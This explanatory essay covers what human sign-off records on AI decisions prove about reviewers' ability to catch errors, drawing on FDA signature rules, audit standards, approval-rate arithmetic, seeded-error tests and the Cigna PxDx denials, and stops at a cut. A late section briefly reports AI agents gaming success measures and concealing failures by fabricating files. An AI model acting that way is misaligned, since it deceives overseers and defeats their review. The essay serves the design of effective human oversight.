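# What a sign-off record proves: human review of AI decisions and the power to catch errors

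## What a sign-off record contains and what it is taken to prove

Many organisations use AI systems to prepare decisions and require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. A bank may do this with credit recommendations, and a software company with AI-written code. The review usually leaves a *sign-off record*, which shows who reviewed what, when, and what they decided. Managers, auditors and regulators read these records as evidence of human oversight. The records are good evidence that a review step took place, but even a complete set may not show whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake.

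Suppose that a loan officer called Keller reviews applications at a bank. An AI system has read an applicant's documents and recommends lending €18,000. Keller looks at the system's summary and clicks a button, and the bank's software stores one line:

`2026-11-12 14:07:31 | case 48213 | recommendation: APPROVE | reviewer: m.keller | decision: APPROVED`

Suppose the AI system mistook a yearly bonus for a monthly one, so the applicant's income looks far higher than it is. Keller may have opened the payslip, compared the figures and missed the error. Keller may have clicked without reading anything. Or the payslip may be in a system that loan officers cannot open, so Keller could not have caught the error even with great care. The software stores the same line in all three cases. An engineer who approves an AI-written change to a payment system leaves a similar line, with a file name in place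 of the case number.

### Three questions about one approval

People who rely on sign-off records need to separate three questions: whether a review happened, whether the reviewer could have found the error, and how often reviewers in that position find errors. Each question calls for a different kind of evidence.

The log line shows that a review happened only in the sense that Keller, or someone with Keller's password, pressed the button. Whether Keller could have found the error depends on the working conditions: what the screen showed, how many minutes each case allowed, whether Keller knows how to read a payslip, and whether the bank lets a loan officer overrule the system. An *opportunity to catch an error* exists when a reviewer has enough information, time, competence and authority to find it if attentive. Even with that opportunity, a reviewer may miss most errors through tiredness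 or misplaced trust. A single case can't show how often reviewers find errors, because one catch may be due to luck.

Frequencies need a few more terms. Say that Keller reviews 1,000 recommendations in a quarter, and that an all-knowing observer could sort them like this:

| | Rejected or corrected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound recommendations | 19 | 931 | 950 |
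| All | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

The *error rate*, *e*, is the share of items reaching the reviewer that are flawed, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The *detection rate*, *h*, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects or corrects, here 30 in 50, or 60%. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects, here 19 in 950, or 2%. The *approval rate* is the share of all items that the reviewer approves, here 951 in 1,000, or 95.1%.

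The bank itself sees only the bottom row. Its software also keeps an *audit trail*, the time-stamped sequence of records from which somebody can reconstruct a decision. In this case, the application arrives at 13:52, the AI system issues its recommendation at 13:53, and Keller opens the case at 14:05 and approves it at 14:07. These records still do not separate the flawed cases from the sound ones, and the bank would have little need for Keller if it could do that itself. It could instead test the review with *seeded errors*, known flaws placed in the work on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches them. If it added enough applications with deliberately misread payslips, for example, it could estimate the detection rate.

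### What a signature has to record

US drug regulation is unusually exact about what an electronic signature must contain. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997, sets the conditions for accepting electronic signatures in place of handwritten ones. It covers electronic records that companies must keep or submit under FDA rules, for instance when they manufacture medicines.

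The FDA (2024) requires every signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The requirement was the same in June 2026 (eCFR, *Signature manifestations*). The time stamp comes from a clock, but "review" is a declaration attached by the signer or whoever designed the form. The signer need not record what they read, for how long or against what standard. If Keller's bank worked under Part 11, its log line would gain a field for the meaning, and that field would contain "review" whether or not Keller had opened the payslip.

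The FDA requires controls against forging or denying a signature. Software must generate a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record, and later changes may not obscure earlier entries. Where the order of steps matters, the system must enforce it. Each signature must belong to one person whose identity the company has verified, and it must stay linked to its record so that nobody can easily copy it onto another. Written policies must hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures, "in order to deter record and signature falsification".

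Two provisions relate more closely to the quality of a review. Companies must determine that the people who use the system have the education, training and experience for their tasks, which is part of having the opportunity to catch errors. They must also validate the system's ability to detect invalid or altered records, but this concerns tampering, and an unaltered record can still contain a wrong answer. The FDA does not ask how many errors a signer finds. When someone signs several records in one session, the first signature requires at least two means of identification, such as a user code and a password, but each later one may require only one. This is sensible as a check on identity, since the person at the keyboard has not changed, but it also makes it easy to approve forty items in a few minutes.

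Part 11 is meant to make electronic records as trustworthy as paper ones, and a signature on paper never measured the signer's ability to catch errors either, so none of this is a defect in the rule. The problem arises when an organization adopts the format, as a bank or a hospital might to meet the EU AI Act's record-keeping duties, and expects it to show that the reviewer's judgment was sound.

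### Why auditors do not accept a signature as proof

Financial auditors met this problem well before AI systems wrote recommendations. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US listed companies must assess their internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep errors out of the accounts. Companies above a certain size must also have an outside auditor report on it. In many of these procedures, a manager reviews figures that somebody else prepared. Auditors call these *management review controls*. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) defines them as reviews of aggregated financial information or estimates by knowledgeable staff, who look for misstatements at an appropriate level of precision. Examples include a finance director comparing each department's spending with its budget and a controller considering whether the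 estimated value of an asset is reasonable. Keller does much the same job, checking a finished product for mistakes and signing it.

Verifying that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness", according to *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), an advocacy and research body for the auditing profession. The CAQ was summarising Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 for its member firms. The staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors, issued the alert in October 2013 on matters that its inspectors had often criticised.

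Auditors have to examine the review itself instead. They trace how the reviewer spots, investigates and resolves significant differences from what was expected. They also ask how large a difference must be before the reviewer looks into it. A finance director who investigates only variances above $1 million will pass a $300,000 error every month, with a genuine signature each time. The level of aggregation also matters. If one department overstates its costs by $2 million and another understates them by the same amount, the errors cancel out in the company total.

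Auditors also consider how often the review takes place and whether the reviewer has the competence and authority for it. The CAQ adds that when a control relies on a report from the company's own systems, its effectiveness depends in part on the controls over that report's accuracy and completeness. The same applies when Keller checks an AI system's recommendation against a summary the system wrote. If the system misread the payslip, the summary repeats the error, so comparing the two won't reveal it.

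The binding standard behind the alert is the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, under which auditors test a control's design separately from its operation. To test the design, they ask whether the control can effectively prevent or detect material errors if people with the necessary competence and authority carry it out as prescribed. This is nearly the question of opportunity. To test the operation, they ask whether such people do carry it out that way. The PCAOB also ranks the tests by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest: asking the staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Documents presumably earn their rank by showing what the reviewer did, so a signature alone may not deserve the same rank.

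Auditors may not infer that a control works merely because their other tests found no misstatements. They must judge how severe a weakness is by whether the controls could fail, regardless of whether they have failed so far. By that reasoning, Keller's bank could not answer doubts about its reviews by pointing out that no bad loan has surfaced yet.

Even so, audits do not measure how often reviewers find errors. The PCAOB lets auditors decide whether a weakness creates a reasonable possibility of misstatement without expressing that possibility as a percentage. Repeating a control does not produce a detection rate either. If the items the auditor re-examines are sound, agreement between auditor and reviewer is little evidence of whether either would catch a flawed one.

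Alert No. 11 still appears to be current. The PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* page listed it in December 2025, and its *All Standards Updates* list no withdrawal through April 2026. The alert never had the force of a rule, because the PCAOB presents such alerts as the views of its staff. AS 2201 does have that force, and the amendments taking effect on 15 December 2026 do not change its paragraphs on testing controls.

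Inspectors also continue to apply this point. In a May 2026 report on the audit firm KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) faulted three audits because the firm had not evaluated the "specific review procedures" that people at the audited company performed. In one case, which resembles the engineer's approval, an industrial company tested and approved changes to an IT system before putting them into use. KPMG selected this control for testing but did not evaluate how the person in charge judged whether the changes had been adequately tested and approved. The PCAOB also found KPMG's test of an automated control over purchases insufficient, because that control used data from the same system. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) includes a case of missing opportunity, in which auditors ignored that a reviewer was working from incomplete information. Such findings concern the auditor's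 evidence and do not establish that the accounts were wrong or that the company's reviewers were careless.

Fogarty and colleagues conducted 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight listed companies and eight with the companies' auditors. The accounting staff said that documenting a judgment in detail prompted more questions, which required more documentation, at rising cost and with no added benefit that they could see. The sample is small, these are the people who bear the cost, and the interviews collected opinions rather than error counts. But the complaint is plausible, because even a long write-up of a review is still a record produced by the reviewer's own side. Some companies instead invited their auditors to sit in on the meetings where managers made the judgments.

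### What sign-offs are good for

The value of a sign-off lies mostly in recording who did what, as in the Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system. Kernel developers introduced sign-offs to track who handled a proposed change, or patch, as it passes through several layers of maintainers. Under the kernel project's instructions for submitting patches, each person who writes a patch or passes it on adds a "Signed-off-by" line, and the order of the lines follows the patch's route. The signers certify that they have the right to pass the code on under an open-source licence, but not that it works. Reviewers use a separate line, "Reviewed-by", to state that they have carried out a technical review and believe the patch is sound. They also state that they do not guarantee it will work properly.

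Recording who acted and in what order has practical uses. If Keller's bank discovers that its AI system has been misreading bonuses since March, it can pull every approval since then and see who handled each case. An audit trail like those the FDA requires makes it risky to backdate an approval or quietly alter one after a loan goes bad.

A signature also identifies a person who must answer for the decision, which matters more when software wrote the draft. Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy, AI agents may not add a Signed-off-by line. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers and shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

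Taking responsibility for a patch does not make anyone better at finding its flaws. According to the Linux kernel instructions, a Reviewed-by line normally improves a patch's chances of being accepted when it comes from someone known to understand the subject and review thoroughly. Maintainers must already know the reviewer's reputation, because the line does not record it.

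## What approval logs can and cannot reveal about a reviewer

Keller's bank cannot judge a reviewer from one log line. Its software can easily compute an approval rate from the thousands of lines it stores, but that rate depends on how many errors the AI system makes as well as on how good the reviewer is.

### One number and three unknowns

A rejection is either a caught error or a false alarm. Caught errors make up *e·h* of all items, because a share *e* is flawed and the reviewer catches a share *h* of those. False alarms make up (1 − *e*)·*f*. The reviewer approves everything else:

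`approval rate = 1 − [e·h + (1 − e)·f]`

In Keller's quarter, caught errors were 3% of all items and false alarms 1.9%, which leaves 95.1% approved. The bank has to work in the other direction. It knows the approval rate and wants *h*, but it doesn't know *e* or *f* either, and one equation cannot fix three unknowns. Suppose that its reviewers approve 97% of items and reject 3%. All of these situations fit:

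| Situation | *e* | *h* | *f* | Flawed share of approved items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Poor AI system, weak reviewer | 20% | 15% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Almost no errors, many false alarms | 0.1% | 50% | 2.95% | 0.05% |
| Reviewer rejects at random, unread | 5% | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Collecting more of the same data does not help. A million log lines would measure the 3% very precisely and still fit every row.

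Outside knowledge narrows the range somewhat. Caught errors cannot exceed total rejections, so *h* is at most the rejection rate divided by *e*. If the bank learned that a fifth of its recommendations were flawed, a 3% rejection rate would mean the reviewer caught at most 15% of the flawed ones. The rejection rate sets no lower limit on *h*, because every rejection might be a false alarm. A sudden change in the AI system is also informative. If a faulty update raised the error rate from 5% to 15%, a reviewer with Keller's abilities would go from rejecting 4.9% of items to rejecting 10.7%. If the rejection rate stayed flat instead, that would suggest the reviewer could not see the new errors.

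The relevant error rate is the one among items that reach the reviewer, which depends on how the organisation selects them. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 topics, with eight versions of the same setup. Yorke then simulated a rule that sends an output to a person whenever a confidence score falls below 0.99. The rule selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version, although all eight versions were about equally accurate. In the default version, the model disagreed with human coders on 30% of all outputs, but on about 55% of those selected for review, as calculated from the accuracy figures. No reviewers took part, and the scores had technical problems. Still, changing a prompt could evidently alter a reviewer's approval rate even if the reviewer judged items in the same way.

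### What an approval means for a single item

People who rely on a signature usually care about one loan or one patch. The chance that an approved item is flawed is the share of items that are flawed and slip through, divided by the share that the reviewer approves:

`P(flawed | approved) = e·(1 − h) / (1 − e·h − (1 − e)·f)`

For Keller, the chance that an approved decision is flawed is 20 in 951, or 2.1%, down from 5% before the review. A reviewer who catches few errors leaves the same signature as one who catches most of them, but their approvals lower this chance by different amounts. If the error rate is again 5% and there are no false alarms, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, the rate in an experiment with planted errors discussed in a later section, lowers it only to about 4.3%. One who catches 90% lowers it to about 0.5%.

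If *h* equals *f*, the formula reduces to *e*, so an approval from someone who rejects at random doesn't change the risk. Clean approvals also don't prove that the reviewer is good. If an AI system errs in 0.5% of cases and its reviewer approves everything unread, about the same share of approvals will be flawed as when the 90% reviewer works with the 5% system.

### What the usual measures can rule out

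Auditors often look at approval rates. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Because of this figure, the EDPS reasonably asks whether the officers exercised independent judgment. But if the system was wrong in 5% of cases, officers who corrected every error would also have followed it 95% of the time. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn against confusing a strong model with "ceremonial" review when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged.

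An approval rate of exactly 100% is more telling because it means the reviewer caught nothing, which is damning if anyone can show that some items were flawed. A manager who wants to avoid a 100% rate can require some rejections, but reviewers can meet a quota by rejecting items at random.

An *override* is a decision against the machine's advice. Where the reviewer can only approve or reject, the override rate is just the rejection rate, and a high one doesn't prove that the reviewer is exercising independent judgment. Medicine has a large literature on overrides, because prescribing software warns doctors about risky doses and drug combinations and records when they dismiss the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of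 overrides that expert reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In one of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy warnings and 78.0% of warnings related to kidney function, so the log would show almost no difference between the two. Yet expert reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

Overrides can also rise for reasons unrelated to errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which shares only its title with Yorke's paper, covers 4,551 judgments by AI models checking compliance work. Elaborate records of the procedure behind the work led some models to confidently reject correct work, but did not make the models miss errors. Human reviewers may react differently, but an override still needs to be checked against the outcome.

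Review time is the only measure in a log that can come close to showing, by itself, that no review took place. In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on doctors at the health insurer Cigna who signed denials that an algorithm had selected. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to open a patient's file. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Even if the numbers are accurate, they show only that the doctors did not examine claims one by one, and many of the denials may have been correct.

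Long review times prove much less than short ones. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, containing two wrong figures. One compares it with the source documents, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Their review times differ, but they would be the same if the second analyst had also spent 28 minutes on the phone before finishing.

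Lijo also borrows a formula from search theory. If a flaw is present, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. With κ at five minutes, Lijo's illustrative value, fifteen minutes of checking would find 95% of flaws, Keller's two minutes would find about 33%, and 1.2 seconds would find 0.4%. However, *V* is time spent searching, but software usually records how long a window was open. If the payslip is in a system that Keller can't open, κ is effectively infinite and more time won't help. A short review can also be sensible, because in Lijo's model a reviewer who knows that the AI system has improved should spend less time checking it.

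Averaging makes review time an even weaker measure. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of nine cases and eighteen and a half minutes on the tenth averages two minutes per case. Management can also push review times up or down. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how fast they cleared cases, while a bank that set a minimum time would probably find many case windows left open and idle. Total throughput is no better as a warning sign. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded reviewers keep approving and reporting their numbers as before, so the institution looks normal from outside.

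Where reviewers correct drafts, the software can count the changes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI system to draft notes of patient visits. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, and 14.9% of the notes with editing data were left unchanged. The physicians also rated 356 drafts and found that 19 contained an error that could cause serious harm, so some drafts did need correcting. But a physician who left a note unchanged may have read it carefully and found it correct.

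Heavy editing is not conclusive either. Among the specialties with data, ear, nose and throat specialists changed the largest share of the words, a median of 34.4%, yet they had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated. Much of this editing was presumably for style, though the numbers are small and the edited and rated notes may not be the same. A reviewer who has to meet a target for edits can also do so by swapping synonyms. A substantive correction does show that the reviewer read at least that passage. Omissions are harder to notice, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation.

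Written reasons have the advantage of being checkable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) checked the reasons that doctors and other prescribers at Boston-area practices had to select whenever they overrode a serious drug-interaction warning. The most common choice was "will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues examined the charts for 121 overrides with this reason that experts had accepted as appropriate, and found that the prescribers had done the monitoring in 43 of them (35.5%). Another 98 overrides had the reason "other", 80 of them with no explanation. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the typical prescriber may do better.

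A recorded reason that contradicts the file is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read the file. A plausible reason shows at most what the reviewer noticed, and reviewers can't explain why they missed an error they never saw. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify decisions in their own words. This rules out choosing a reason from a menu, but a reviewer could still paste in a sentence or use one written by another AI system.

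Complaints and reversals at least come from outside the review. ProPublica reports that Cigna denied a patient's claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent doctor overturned it seven months after the test. The reversal proves that one wrong decision got through, but complaints are a poor guide to how many do. US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour. Cigna expected people to appeal only 5% of the denials from its automated system. An organisation can lower its appeal rate further by making appeals slow or confusing.

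Customers also complain about only one kind of error. A customer whom Keller's bank wrongly refuses may protest, but one who wrongly receives an €18,000 loan has no reason to. That error shows up months later, if at all, as a missed payment among those of customers who lost their jobs.

### Reviewing a random sample again

The bank can solve for the unknowns once someone establishes the truth about some of the items. One way is to draw a random sample of past decisions and have a second person judge them without knowing what Keller decided. The EDPS describes two ways for two people to check the same case. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can judge the case independently. The bank needs independent judgments because they limit the first reviewer's influence on the second. The sample should include both approved and rejected items, because the bank needs both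 to calculate a detection rate and because the second reviewer could otherwise guess that Keller had approved everything in it.

Suppose the second review finds flaws in 2.1% of the 951 items Keller approved and 61% of the 49 Keller rejected. Keller then missed about 20 errors and caught about 30, for a detection rate of 60%. The other 19 rejected items were sound, out of about 950 sound items in total, so the false-alarm rate is about 2%.

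The approvals take more work to check than the rejections. The bank can recheck all 49 rejections, but in a random sample of 100 approvals it should expect only about two flawed ones, and it has roughly a one-in-nine chance of finding none. If it finds two, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of flawed approvals runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Keller's detection rate could then be anywhere from about 31% to 93%, a range too wide to be of much use.

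Finding a reviewer's missed errors by checking approvals a second time takes longer as the AI's error rate falls. With an error rate of 1% and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, there is one missed error in about 990 approvals. If each second review takes twenty minutes, finding each miss would take about 330 hours. A modest audit may therefore yield little. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-written drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false passage, and the least experienced one left it in. This result is useful, but it is based on only one fabrication.

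A sample without any flaws shows only that the error rate is probably below some threshold. Lijo gives the standard rule that, for 95% confidence, the number of clean audits needed is about three divided by that threshold. An example with a threshold of about 0.85% requires 352. Keller's bank would need about 600 to show that fewer than 0.5% of its approvals are flawed. Even then, it would have certified the loans and not Keller, since a good AI system with an idle reviewer would pass the same test.

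The second reviewer makes mistakes too. Someone with Keller's false-alarm rate of 2% would object to about 19 of the 931 sound approvals, nearly as many as the 20 real misses, so somebody has to settle the disagreements. Slight and colleagues had a second reader check 80 of their 338 charts and a third person resolve disputes. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a similar procedure for 300 randomly sampled overrides of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. The reviewers knew they were looking at overrides but not how often each prescriber overrode warnings. They agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

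High agreement between the two reviewers suggests that the first was careful, but both may have lacked the same information. If neither Keller nor the second reviewer can open the payslips, both will miss every misread bonus, and the bank will calculate a detection rate that is far too high. The second reviewer therefore needs better access and more time than Keller, which adds to the cost.

Random samples have other uses that may justify some of the expense. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to document the method and size of the samples they use to test AI systems. ICO's *Human review* guidance also calls for a way to re-review or overturn decisions, for instance if there is "one rogue human reviewer". Different kinds of decision should be sampled separately, because an average can hide differences in how they were reviewed.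 The ICO describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up a successful candidate's whole file but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. The EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, so it may find an error too late for the person concerned.

With seeded errors, the bank doesn't have to search for rare flaws, because it decides how many to plant and already knows the answers. It needs far fewer items and no second reviewer to establish the truth. It can also use the log to work out how often its AI system is wrong. Suppose that Keller catches 60% of planted errors (*h*) and wrongly rejects 2% of applications that the bank knows to be sound (*f*). Rearranging the approval-rate formula gives the AI system's error rate as the rejection rate minus *f*, divided by *h* minus *f*. If Keller rejects 4.9% of ordinary items, the error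 rate is 2.9% divided by 58%, or 5%. All of this assumes that Keller treats the planted errors like real ones and that they are about as hard to find.

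## What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

Keller's bank can learn from a test with seeded errors that Keller catches 60% of misread payslips, but not why Keller misses the other 40%. Perhaps loan officers can't open the payslips, or the caseload leaves two minutes per applicant, or Keller stopped concentrating after forty sound recommendations in a row. The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining Keller will not help if loan officers still can't open the payslips.

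Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions under which a person who supervises an AI system can reduce its risks. *Causal power* means being able to change what the system does or what follows from it. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would reduce it. *Self-control* means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. People may lack it if they are severely short of sleep or if their job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues' example of someone without such intentions is a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

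All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the task. Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that standard, a reviewer who could not have known about an error is not responsible for missing it, even if they signed off on the decision.

Competence is not a fifth condition, because a competent person is roughly someone who knows what to do and can do it, which the other conditions already cover. An employer still has reason to treat it separately, since it can hire and train for competence. In terms of working conditions, the list might look like this:

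| Working condition | Condition it mainly serves | How it can be missing at Keller's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Epistemic access | The payslip is in a system that loan officers cannot open |
| Time | Epistemic access | The caseload leaves two minutes per application |
| Competence | Epistemic access | Keller has never learned how payslips show yearly bonuses |
| Authority | Causal power | The software resubmits rejected cases until somebody approves them |
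| Attention | Self-control, fitting intentions | Keller has approved forty cases in a row and clicks on the next one |

In every row, the bank's software stores the same approval under Keller's name. A reviewer who has the opportunity to catch an error still has to pay attention to use it, and the employer also influences that attention by how it designs the job.

### Authority and competence

A reviewer with a reject button may still have no authority. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure in which everyone ignores the supervisor's input by default. An approval log cannot show whether a rejection would have had any effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that people who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so create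 an illusion of human control.

Reviewers may also have real authority to override the system but find it burdensome to use. If they must file a report for every override, Sterz and colleagues suggest, some may let an output stand because they doubt they could justify changing it. But having to explain a decision can also make people more careful, so the requirement could help or hurt. The effect probably depends partly on whether reviewers must explain approvals too. If Keller has to write a page to reject a loan but only click to approve one, the extra work gives Keller a reason to approve.

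Competence helps a reviewer catch errors, but an experiment with mammograms suggests that it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. These figures may slightly understate how often readers rejected a wrong suggestion, since a reader could reject it and then choose another wrong category.

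The AI product was a simulation, and users would probably soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong in 30% of cases. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later.

### Evidence from outside the AI system

Even an expert needs something to compare the output with. *Counting the Bandages*, the October 2026 paper by Lijo that supplied the formula for review time, also reports an experiment that varied how much of the source material a reviewer could see. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received one-page briefs, written by another AI model, that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The companies had filed their accounts after the models' training data ended, so the reviewer could not know the figures from memory.

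Lijo planted one wrong figure in each flawed draft, for example a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could check the draft with a tool that showed one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine look-ups covered every line. Each setting had 25 flawed drafts:

| Look-ups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

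The model was the same in every row, so the difference came from access to the accounts. The zero in the first row is partly due to the scoring, which gave no credit for finding a number suspicious unless the reviewer replaced it with the true one. Some errors leave traces in the draft itself. When the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief, it appeared twice, and the reviewer caught 89% of these errors when it had at least one look-up. For the other kinds, the rate was between 44% and 67%.

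This test covered one AI model and does not show how often people would catch such errors. But a person without the accounts would have the same difficulty, because a revenue figure from the wrong quarter looks just as plausible as the right one. Keller is in this position when the only evidence on the screen is the AI system's own summary of the payslip.

Reviewers of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, need evidence about the steps as well as the result. An agent may produce a correct output for the wrong reasons, for example by exploiting a flaw in how its success is measured. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, therefore holds that users must review how an agent worked as well as what it produced. If an agent wrote both a change to a payment system and the tests for it, the engineer reviewing the change learns little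 from seeing the tests pass.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers tend to assume code is correct if it passes its tests, and to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. It also cites work in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. One remedy it proposes is to compare the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. The log is independent evidence, but it may be far longer than the summary, and the reviewer may not have time to read it.

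### Time

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, according to ProPublica, and they lacked evidence as well as time. The insurer kept a list, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of procedures and the diagnoses that justified them. When a claim's diagnosis was not on the list for that procedure, the software marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," said one former Cigna doctor. More time would have made little difference unless the doctors had also opened the files.

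The arrangement saved money because reviewing a claim was expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said reviewing every denial manually would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna says it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

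Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language rules out letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also requires a licensed professional to make such decisions, and Drozd wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

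At this stage a court has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors worked this way. He dismissed all the claims for the denied benefits, with permission to amend, mainly because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about the use of PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their cases.

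In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) has since denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027 and mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the 90% error rate in some viral posts about AI denials concerns a different insurer, UnitedHealth.

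An organisation does not need a lawsuit to find out whether its reviewers have enough time. It can draw up a time budget from its caseload and staffing:

`hours needed per day = cases per day × minutes needed per case / 60`

One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to an internal scorecard that ProPublica saw. That is about 3,000 per working day. If it takes five minutes to open a patient's file and compare it with the policy, the doctor would have needed 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. In an eight-hour day spent on nothing else, the doctor could have given each claim at most 9.6 seconds on average.

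Keller's 1,000 recommendations per quarter come to about 16 per working day. If the bank sets aside four hours a day for reviews, Keller has 15 minutes for each. As calculated earlier with Lijo's formula, that is enough to find 95% of flaws. Suppose the bank uses the AI system to handle three times as many applications but gives Keller no more time. Each of the 48 daily cases then gets five minutes, and by the same formula, Keller would find 63% of flaws. If Keller instead spent 15 minutes on each of 16 cases and approved the other 32 without checking them, Keller would find only about 32%.

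That comparison assumes Keller can start searching immediately. If it takes four minutes to find and open the right payslip, only one of the five minutes is left to read it, and the detection rate falls to about 18%. Checking a third of the cases thoroughly would then be better, at about 30%. Under either plan, the bank's software records 48 completed reviews a day.

The hard part of a time budget is estimating how many minutes each case needs, which the bank could do by timing careful reviewers. Like recorded review times, the budget can show that a proper review was impossible, but not that one took place. But the bank can calculate the budget before it installs the AI system, when nobody yet knows how often the system errs.

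### Attention

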